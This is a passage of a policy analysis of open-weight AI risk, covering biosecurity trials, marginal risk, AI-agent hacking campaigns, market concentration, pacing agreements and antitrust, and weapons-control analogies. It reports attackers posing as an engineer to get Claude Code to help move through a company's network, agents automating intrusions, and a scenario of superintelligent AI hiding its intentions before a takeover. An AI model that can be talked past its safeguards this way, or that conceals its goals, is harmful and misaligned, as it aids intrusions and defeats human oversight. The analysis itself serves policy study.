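The study mainly measured whether people could complete three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group, a difference far too small to be meaningful. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and people tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

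This is only somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because so few people finished that the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants used closed models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The filters that normally screen for dangerous requests were off, so these models are a reasonable stand-in for altered open-weight models of the same ability. But open-weight models had roughly matched GPT-5 on general ability by April 2026, so people can now download better models than most participants used for most of the trial. People may also have become better at using models.

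Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Some things were also easier in the trial than they would be for a terrorist, who would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the separate steps into one project.

### Harm beyond what was already possible

How much blame open-weight models deserve for an attack depends on what the attackers could have done without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk, meaning the harm that open-weight models make possible beyond what closed models and existing tools already permit. Their test for it has six steps:

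1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found gaps in six. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk considerable for faked intimate images but low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had yet shown that criminals were succeeding with them.

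The 2026 campaigns have changed that last point, and the test can be applied to Vapor Panda's campaign. Vapor Panda is an espionage group that has attacked governments and companies since 2021. It already broke into networks without AI, and its AI agents used familiar techniques, but they were much faster than hacking by hand. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

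DeepSeek added much less to what attackers could already do with closed models. Vapor Panda used a second commercial model in the same campaign. Deepwatch, a security firm, describes another suspected Chinese operation that used DeepSeek for planning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. TeamT5 found a third group that posed as an engineer testing a Taiwanese company's systems and got Claude Code to help it move through them. Attackers don't need such tricks with DeepSeek, and TeamT5's chief analyst says the safeguards on Western models take much more effort to bypass.

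DeepSeek's weak safeguards may also have mattered more than its published weights. Press accounts of the campaign don't establish whether Vapor Panda ran the model on its own machines or paid for an online service. If it paid for a service, publishing the weights made no direct difference to this attack, though the group could run the model itself if the provider closed its account.

ARTEX is easy to notice at present because it leaves its own name in files and accounts and fills logs with failed attempts. Replacing old keys and fixing known flaws promptly would block many of the routes it takes. However, attackers can remove the name, and a defender who takes a day to respond will struggle against an attacker who issues 1,500 commands an hour. Most of these figures come from one company, which is the largest source of uncertainty. On the evidence so far, AI agents added a large risk in this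 case and open weights added a modest one.

An open-weight model's marginal risk also changes over time. It rises if closed models become harder to misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with baselines such as these closed models. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow.

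### Whether small harms will prompt action before large ones

Scott Alexander thinks society can wait and see how people misuse open weights. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the public resists preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once a small one happens. Campaigning in advance is therefore worth the political downsides only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

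He expects misuse to give more warning. He predicts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage by hacking, and that governments will act long before the internet collapses. He considers bioterrorism worse, but says that most bioterrorists have been incompetent and that AI will make their attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. His example is an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. Once the public learned that AI had helped, he says, governments would panic and ban everything.

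Alexander also gives a strong argument against his own view. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack between the time AI makes bioterrorism twice as effective and the time it makes it a thousand times as effective, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe. He acknowledges this risk but thinks that better tools will also lead to more attempts, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

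The events of autumn 2026 partly support him on hacking. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that in November, after a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of such technology, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced attack abilities and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. The changes came within weeks of CrowdStrike's report, though Beijing also had strategic reasons to want tighter control. But they mainly concerned hacking, and a developer that makes its model worse at breaking into networks hasn't necessarily reduced the biological risk.

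A doubling might also be hard to detect. Hong and colleagues would probably have missed a twofold effect even in a controlled experiment with 153 people. After a real attack, investigators would have to find out that the attacker had used AI and that it had helped. The developer of a closed model might have records of its use, but if the attacker downloaded the model, the only record may be on the attacker's computer.

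Nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, however quickly they react. ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. A ban after the first small attack would keep better models from being released. Alexander's argument therefore works if large attacks need those better models, but not if someone could carry out a much larger attack with the same model by giving it better tools or training it further.

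## Oligopoly and cartel, and what open weights do to each

Premise 7 of the argument from control is that people who can download a capable model need not accept the prices, terms or pace that a few large firms prefer. Whether this is true depends on what kind of power those firms have. Firms in an oligopoly can each charge high prices because customers have few alternatives, and the oligopoly lasts as long as customers keep buying from the same few firms. A cartel depends on its members keeping an agreement, so it can fail as soon as a member cheats or an outsider offers what the members are withholding.

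### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so large firms count for most of the total. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. In an invented market where four AI companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

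Now suppose that ten small companies begin hosting open-weight models and win 2 points each, while the four original firms shrink in proportion:

32² + 24² + 16² + 8² + (10 × 2²) = 1,960

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The newcomers have brought this market's index most of the way down to that threshold.

The index depends on whether one counts hosts or developers, and usage or revenue. If all ten hosts run the same developer's model, customers have ten new sellers but only one new developer, with a 20% share, and the index counted by developer is 2,320. Counting revenue instead of usage makes an even bigger difference, because hosts of open-weight models charge so little. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report that found open models account for 20% of usage,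 measured in tokens, but only 4% of revenue. If the ten hosts in the example shared 4% of revenue, the index would be about 2,770, not far below where it started.

### Chips and cloud computing

Open weights do little to weaken the firms that supply computing power, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. Grogan describes Nvidia as dominant in chips for training but facing different competition in chips for running models, where cost per token matters more than raw power. That competition comes from other very large companies, such as Amazon, which designs one chip for training and another for running models. Cheap models may also increase total chip sales by leading people to use AI more. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* suggests that Microsoft, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which all signed Nvidia's letter supporting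 open weights, probably see open models as a source of demand.

The large cloud companies can profit whether customers choose open or closed models. Grogan reports that Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and that both developers spend much of this money on computing from their investors. Grogan thinks the arrangement inflated both training costs and company valuations, though this is hard to prove. Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, so a customer who leaves OpenAI for a Chinese model may still pay Microsoft.

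ChatGPT users have challenged one of these ties in court, alleging that Microsoft harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

In March 2026 Grogan declared that the era of companies like OpenAI selling large general models was over, because open models had caught up and the cost of running them was approaching zero. Investors evidently disagreed, since OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures reported by Axios. Investors can be wrong, but the Axios reporter admits having suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could ruin funds that had bet everything on the leading laboratories, and both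 laboratories have greatly increased their revenue since then.

Mozilla's figures imply that closed models earn about six times as much per token as open ones. At that ratio, open models could double their share of usage to 40% and still earn only 10% of revenue. The price difference can be larger for a single user. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

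Buyers have several reasons to pay more for closed models. The best ones are still months ahead, which can easily justify the price if a mistake would waste a programmer's afternoon. Closed developers also sell service guarantees and binding promises of confidentiality, as the software developer Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up*. Security may matter too. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 test by CAISI in which agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the test, so the weakness was in DeepSeek's models and not in open weights in general.

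*State of AI* (2026) tried to measure how much buyers care about price, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Models that cost 10% less had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and the paper concluded that closed developers keep their pricing power for important work. That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Expensive models tend to be better, and better models attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most used models at nearly $2 per million tokens, but we can't tell from this how many customers would have left if Anthropic had charged $4.

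Alderson argues that if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would switch to open-weight models, which dozens of companies host for less than a tenth of the price per token. He compares these models to generic drugs, which force the makers of branded drugs to cut prices on old treatments and earn their profits from new ones.

An invented example shows how open models limit the price of closed ones. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a company if the best closed model does it and $70 if an open model does it, and the open model costs $5 to use. The open model leaves the company $65 better off, so the company will pay up to $35 for the closed one. Without the open model, it would pay up to $100. If the open model improves until its work is worth $90 and still costs $5, the most the closed developer can charge falls to $15. Open models can therefore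 save money for people who never use them, and market shares would not show this saving. But the closed developer can still charge for whatever its model does better.

### Hosts and applications

Open weights have increased competition most in hosting. Any company with enough servers can offer the same model, so a host that charges far more than its computing costs will lose customers to a cheaper one. Specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks compete with the large cloud companies. The Open Source Initiative reports that the cost of running open models has fallen sixfold to fiftyfold in three years, though better chips and methods must account for some of that.

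Firms that build on models benefit because they can change supplier, as the bank Revolut did when it moved its engineers to Chinese models. But the closed developers also sell applications, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that open weights compete mainly with the model, which is only one part of what these developers sell. A laboratory can also earn money from software that coordinates many agents, data that nobody else has, or its existing relationships with customers. A laboratory that mostly sells access to a model could lose its profit margin before it has built up any of these.

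### Who supplies open-weight models

The supply of open-weight models is itself concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million, and Meta's Llama had 476 million. Those two families would contribute about 2,700 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of downloads, so by this measure open-weight models are nearly as concentrated as the four-firm market in the example.

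Downloads are a poor measure of market share, though. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from bots and from automated tests that fetch the same model repeatedly. About three-quarters of the downloads were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, and in February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as six rival organisations combined. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one to the count. Closed models can't be downloaded, so a large share of downloads doesn't show whether open models are taking customers from closed ones.

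Usage data rank the companies differently. On OpenRouter in January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31% of open-model tokens and Xiaomi's processed 27%. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to zero in a year. These figures cover only the ten most popular open models each month, which may undercount Qwen because its users are spread over many models. Lambert and Brand find that downloads and usage both show the larger trend, the shift from American to Chinese models.

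Researchers' choices are concentrated too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers that used a single family of language models. Qwen accounted for about half of the open-weight choices, while Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 1.9% and 0.7% of all the single-family papers. Researchers who want to be independent of OpenAI have thousands of models to choose from, but they will quite likely end up depending on Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

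### Why firms give their weights away

Whether the supply continues depends on why companies release models that cost them millions. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness by averaging six ratings, including how freely the developer shared its weights, data and licence. In their economic model, a firm increases openness until one more step no longer pays:

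extra revenue now + extra revenue later = extra cost

The cost of releasing a model's weights is mostly help to competitors and lost sales of access. Later revenue comes from people who build on the model, because the firm can use their improvements, data and bug reports in its next version. Jamison and Yu estimate that current revenue covers less than half of the cost, so firms must expect most of the benefit later.

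Openness also attracts fewer additional users as models get better. In Jamison and Yu's estimates, the effect of openness on adoption is 6.453 − 14.923 × quality, where quality runs from 0 to 1, so the effect reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43. The typical model in the data scored 0.17 and the best scored 0.575, so greater openness would have reduced adoption for some of the strongest models. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run themselves, which makes the freedom to do so less valuable.

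Their estimate of the long-run benefit, that a hundred additional developers building on a model raise the quality of its successor by 0.05, is less reliable. It is based on only 62 pairs of successive models, and firms with popular models may improve quickly for other reasons. The data also include no firms that keep all their models closed. Jamison and Yu's conclusion that firms have less reason to be open near the frontier is partly an assumption, since they assumed a cost of openness that rises as a firm approaches the frontier.

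*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model. If a firm would earn the same from an AI of a certain quality whether it was open or closed, it would earn more from a slightly better one by keeping it closed. Staying closed also becomes less valuable as a competitor's AI improves. A firm that is behind therefore has more reason to publish its weights than the leader does.

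Recent behaviour fits this theory only in part. OpenAI has published gpt-oss but not its best models, and Meta published Llama for years before it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship. But Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 when the model was close to the best American ones. A Chinese company may gain less by staying closed, because many foreign customers would hesitate to send it their data but would run its model on their own machines.

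### What happens if they stop

The strongest open-weight models come from a small number of large firms, which can restrict or stop their open releases. Alderson sees this happening already. Alibaba has released some models first, or only, through its paid service, and the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, has made its licence more permissive. If most of the others stopped releasing open weights, he argues, a handful of companies could raise prices towards what their customers are willing to pay, which in his own case is ten times what he pays now.

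The history of open weights is more reassuring. Lambert and Brand describe three periods in which models from one region accounted for more than half of downloads, led first by Mistral, then by Meta's Llama 3, and then by DeepSeek and Qwen. Each time a leader slowed down, another company took its place, so users still had strong open models after Meta's retreat.

But that pattern depends on firms making separate decisions. Chinese developers now supply most of the open models that people use, and one government could restrict all of them at once. Beijing's autumn 2026 proposal to limit exports of such technology threatens the supply much more than Meta's change of policy did. Models already in circulation would still limit prices for the tasks they can do, but they would limit prices for new abilities less and less as closed models improved.

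### What holds a cartel together

A cartel, unlike an oligopoly, has to keep its members from cheating on an agreement. If five firms agree to charge $10, any one of them can win a lot of business by quietly charging $9. George Stigler's article *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) argued that such agreements depend on members being able to detect secret price cuts. Detection is easier when there are few members, because each notices when it loses customers. A cartel also needs barriers to entry, or outsiders will take the business that its members have given up.

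A price-fixing agreement among the leading laboratories would meet only some of these conditions. Few firms are at the frontier, and building a frontier model costs enough to keep most others out. The laboratories publish their prices per token, so everyone would notice an open price cut. Secret cuts would be much harder to detect. A laboratory could give a large customer a private discount, loosen its usage limits, or sell a better model at the old price. Because models improve every few months, rivals would struggle to tell cheating from ordinary progress.

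Open weights weaken such a cartel further, because companies can compete with it by hosting open models, without building a frontier model themselves. If the cartel charged far more than its models' advantage over open ones was worth, customers could switch to hosts outside the cartel. The cartel could still overcharge for abilities that open models lack.

Public evidence of price-fixing would probably come from a lawsuit or an official investigation. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes cases over software that hotels and landlords allegedly used to coordinate prices, but its only case against AI laboratories concerns the pace of development. The lack of a price-fixing case against the laboratories in the update is weak evidence that they compete on price, because successful price-fixing is secret. The hotel cases show that companies can face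 a price-fixing claim without having met to agree on prices. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a claim against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly fed private data into the same pricing software and mostly followed its recommendations.

### The proposals to slow down together

The agreement people actually proposed in 2026 concerned the pace of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on leading developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, he worried that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed that independent evaluators first work inside each company with access much like an employee's,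 that companies then coordinate their pace, and that governments finally cooperate across borders. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

If companies made and kept such an agreement, it would be a cartel in the sense used here, however good their reasons. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that it would greatly benefit Anthropic and other established firms, because new companies would struggle to meet the accompanying regulations. A post written on behalf of Anthropic and archived by The Code claims that challengers would gain instead, including those that publish their weights, because Anthropic's preferred version would limit the very best models and not companies that are catching up.

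The reply is partly right. A limit that binds only the leaders helps the firms behind them, until those firms catch up and the limit applies to them too. But the leaders could also benefit from a slower race. If they agreed to slow the growth of their training runs, they could save enormous sums without fearing that another party to the agreement would overtake them. This is a concern even if Amodei is sincere.

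Enforcing a limit on pace would be difficult, because training runs are easier to hide than prices. Amodei's evaluators could solve this problem, since people with inside access to every laboratory would be well placed to notice a member training faster than it had promised. Their monitoring would make a safety agreement more credible and an anticompetitive agreement more stable. Their independence matters in either case. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a lot to lose by displeasing Anthropic.

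### Rivals outside the agreement

Even perfect monitoring of members wouldn't stop outsiders. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. An agreement relieves that pressure between its members, but the group still competes with everyone outside it.

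How long this takes to matter depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how much the leaders slow down. If outsiders keep improving at their present rate, then:

months until they catch up = lag in months ÷ (1 − leaders' speed as a fraction of outsiders' speed)

The table applies this to lags of four and seven months, roughly the range of the 2026 estimates.

| Leaders' speed compared with outsiders' | Catch-up from 4 months behind | Catch-up from 7 months behind |
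|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months |
| Four-fifths speed | 20 months | 35 months |

The main uncertainty is whether outsiders could progress as quickly without leaders to copy. The Manhattan Institute reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If copying explains most of the outsiders' progress, they would slow down as they approached the leaders, and an agreement could last for years. If they rely mainly on their own research, the table is a better guide. American limits on chip exports would slow Chinese developers in either case.

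Developers outside the agreement that are months behind would probably keep developing more capable models, because they have made no promise to slow down and overtaking the American laboratories would be very profitable. Amodei would rather have regulation that covers every American frontier developer, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily, but American regulators can't order Moonshot or DeepSeek to slow down. That would take the international cooperation in his third step. An outsider that publishes its weights would weaken the agreement more than one that keeps them, because anyone could then use and improve a model that exceeds the agreed limit.

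An agreement that fails after eight months may still be worthwhile, though. Developers who slow down for safety gain time to test their models and fix problems, whereas a price cartel achieves little once outsiders undercut it. Rivals' likely response is therefore a much better argument against a permanent slowdown than against a short one. Members would also have to give up much of their lead, and they would be more tempted to leave as outsiders got closer.

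### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could view an agreement on the pace of AI development as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that protects joint research ventures would only partly protect such an agreement.

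Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding among its members would endanger the public. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

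On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying users across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they don't dismiss the dangers of AI. Their lead lawyer says AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements.

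Press accounts of the suit contain little evidence of an agreement. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes executives who endorsed a proposal in public, but no timetable, no agreed limit on training and no penalty for exceeding a limit. A court may want more evidence before it finds an agreement, and a cartel would certainly need more than public endorsements to work. The case continues, and in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

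### The request for a safe harbour

The laboratories want legal protection, often called a safe harbour, for cooperating with each other. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the year's defence bill.

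Some evidence suggests that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame the lack of cooperation on their companies' lawyers, who worry about antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this worse in late 2024 by withdrawing guidance on how competitors may work together. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention.

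Antitrust officials are mostly unconvinced by the case for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for rules that limit competition.

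Much of this disagreement comes from treating exchanges of safety information and agreements on pace as the same kind of cooperation. Telling a competitor about a security flaw is unlikely to break the law. The agencies took that view of sharing technical information on cyberattacks in 2014, and similar guidance could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models. But the 2014 statement doesn't clearly apply to agreements about how fast to train or when to release a model. Kanter's assurance is therefore persuasive for exchanges of information, but the laboratories' legal worries are more justified for agreements on pace. Exempting those agreements would also do the most damage if the laboratories' motives turned out to be commercial.

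Companies can already ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a particular plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, report that the department revived these letters in July 2026 but withdrew a 1987 letter a month later. A letter also covers only the department's own intentions and wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, so a laboratory that wanted certainty about a joint slowdown would need an act of Congress.

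### A trade of protection for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving the safe harbour only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories could then cooperate on frontier safety and on preventing distillation, while hosting companies competed to sell access to the released models. American companies that now build on Qwen or DeepSeek would have a domestic alternative with a release schedule they could plan around.

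The idea addresses the worry that firms might stop releasing weights, because a laboratory that stopped would lose its protection. It also uses competition from older models to limit what cooperating laboratories could charge, which is sensible if a government has already decided to let them cooperate.

The rule's weakness is the word "capable". A laboratory would have every reason to release the weakest model that qualified, and Jamison and Yu's work suggests that openness may cost a firm more as its models approach the frontier. A strict rule would fix that, but the stronger models it released could not be recalled, including any whose dangers the evaluators had missed. The Manhattan Institute accepts that a release must be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratories' best work. It admits that few models may meet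 all three conditions. At times, none might. If the best Chinese open model were already too dangerous to publish by American standards, no American release could both beat it and pass the evaluation.

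## Comparisons with the control of weapons

People on both sides of the argument about open weights compare AI with weapons. In February 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said that open-sourcing big models "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that he was calling for a ban on such releases. The next month the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued over a similar comparison on X. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen answered that if AI really was like the atomic bomb, OpenAI ought to have wartime security against spies, and that it plainly didn't. Opponents of restrictions have also adapted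 a slogan from the American gun lobby, saying that when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI.

### Scarce materials and disobedient outlaws

Anyone can learn roughly how an atomic bomb works, but building one takes materials that very few people can make, so governments can keep bombs scarce by guarding the materials. The similar argument for controlling AI is that training methods are public but the chips are hard to get.

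The slogan "when guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" rests on a different argument, that a law changes the behaviour only of people who obey it. If hospitals and security firms give up capable models and criminals keep theirs, the ban makes the criminals relatively stronger. This happens only if criminals can get the banned thing about as easily as before. A ban on plutonium doesn't have this effect, because criminals can't get plutonium either. Both arguments therefore depend on whether there is some ingredient that a person who ignores the law still can't obtain.

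They also depend on what happens when everybody has the technology. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares Mark Zuckerberg's case for wide access to arming all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats. That exception is a real problem for Zuckerberg's case, but the gun comparison assumes part of what Wroe needs to show. A model that finds a flaw in software can also help repair it, which has no equivalent for guns.

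### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that control can work when the knowledge is public. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had three young physicists with no weapons experience try to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but lacked fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as its rough measure of what one bomb takes.

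Most of the cost of a nuclear bomb is in making the enriched uranium or plutonium. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, and more than 80% of that went to the two sites that produced these materials. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%. The plants are large, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that other states can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders.

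President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and no terrorist group has ever built one. Controls on nuclear material don't fully explain why so few countries have the bomb, since many that could have built one chose not to, often because an ally promised to protect them. Terrorists had no such reason to hold back, so their failure is better evidence that the controls worked. The controls are very important because there is no reliable defence against a nuclear attack. States rely on threatening to retaliate, which doesn't work against a group with no territory.

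Like producing fissile material, pretraining a frontier model requires a lot of specialized equipment. At the rate DeepSeek achieved per chip, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 34,000 chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 50 megawatts, as much power as tens of thousands of homes use. A developer could spread the run over several sites but would still have to obtain the chips.

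Hinton's comparison with a shop selling bombs fails once a model's weights are public, because the shop would need a separate bomb for each customer, whereas one copy of the model can supply everyone. The comparison also exaggerates the danger, because a model isn't itself a weapon, and someone who downloads one to help with a biological attack still needs a laboratory.

Another difference, according to Klyman and Piliero, is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use and AI has none. A model that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. They are right about AI but overstate how clear the nuclear line is. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer, for a bomb. Inspectors can at least measure how far a sample has been enriched, but they cannot tell from any measurement of a data centre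 what people will do with the model it trains.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Controls on chemical weapons cover both the weapons and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to declare plants that handle the chemicals it lists and to admit inspectors. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspections work less well against a government that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, again in 2017.

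Many precursors of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so governments can't simply ban them. One ingredient of mustard gas is also used in ballpoint ink. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies and built a sarin plant thought to have cost about $30 million. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Skill was still a barrier after the cult got past the controls. It had money, trained chemists and a large building, but its sarin was impure and it had no good way to spread it.

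Chemical attacks are too rare to measure how much precursor controls prevent them, but illegal drugs offer some evidence. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines the effects of a 1995 operation in which American authorities disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity nearly recovered within eighteen. Drug makers have more reason than terrorists to find new suppliers, because they have steady customers, but the result suggests that controls on a widely traded ingredient can have a large but temporary effect.

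Biological weapons are harder to control because someone can grow any quantity from a few cells or virus particles, in a laboratory that looks like any other. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for years after signing it. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail for roughly $100,000. Attackers also have an advantage because vaccines take a long time to develop and distribute.

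AI chips are more like chemical weapon precursors than plutonium, because they have an enormous legitimate market and a government can watch large buyers more easily than small ones. A small pretraining run would be hard to distinguish from a data centre's ordinary work, much as a small order of chemicals attracts little attention. Released weights are more like a virus, because one copy is enough to make any number of others, although copying a file doesn't take the skill that handling a virus does.

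### Firearms and printed guns

Governments control guns mainly where people buy them, through permits, background checks and serial numbers. A pistol costs a few hundred dollars. Gun factories are easy to find, but Americans already own around 400 million guns, which last for decades. If the slogan "when guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns" were right, laws on legal purchases would barely affect crime.

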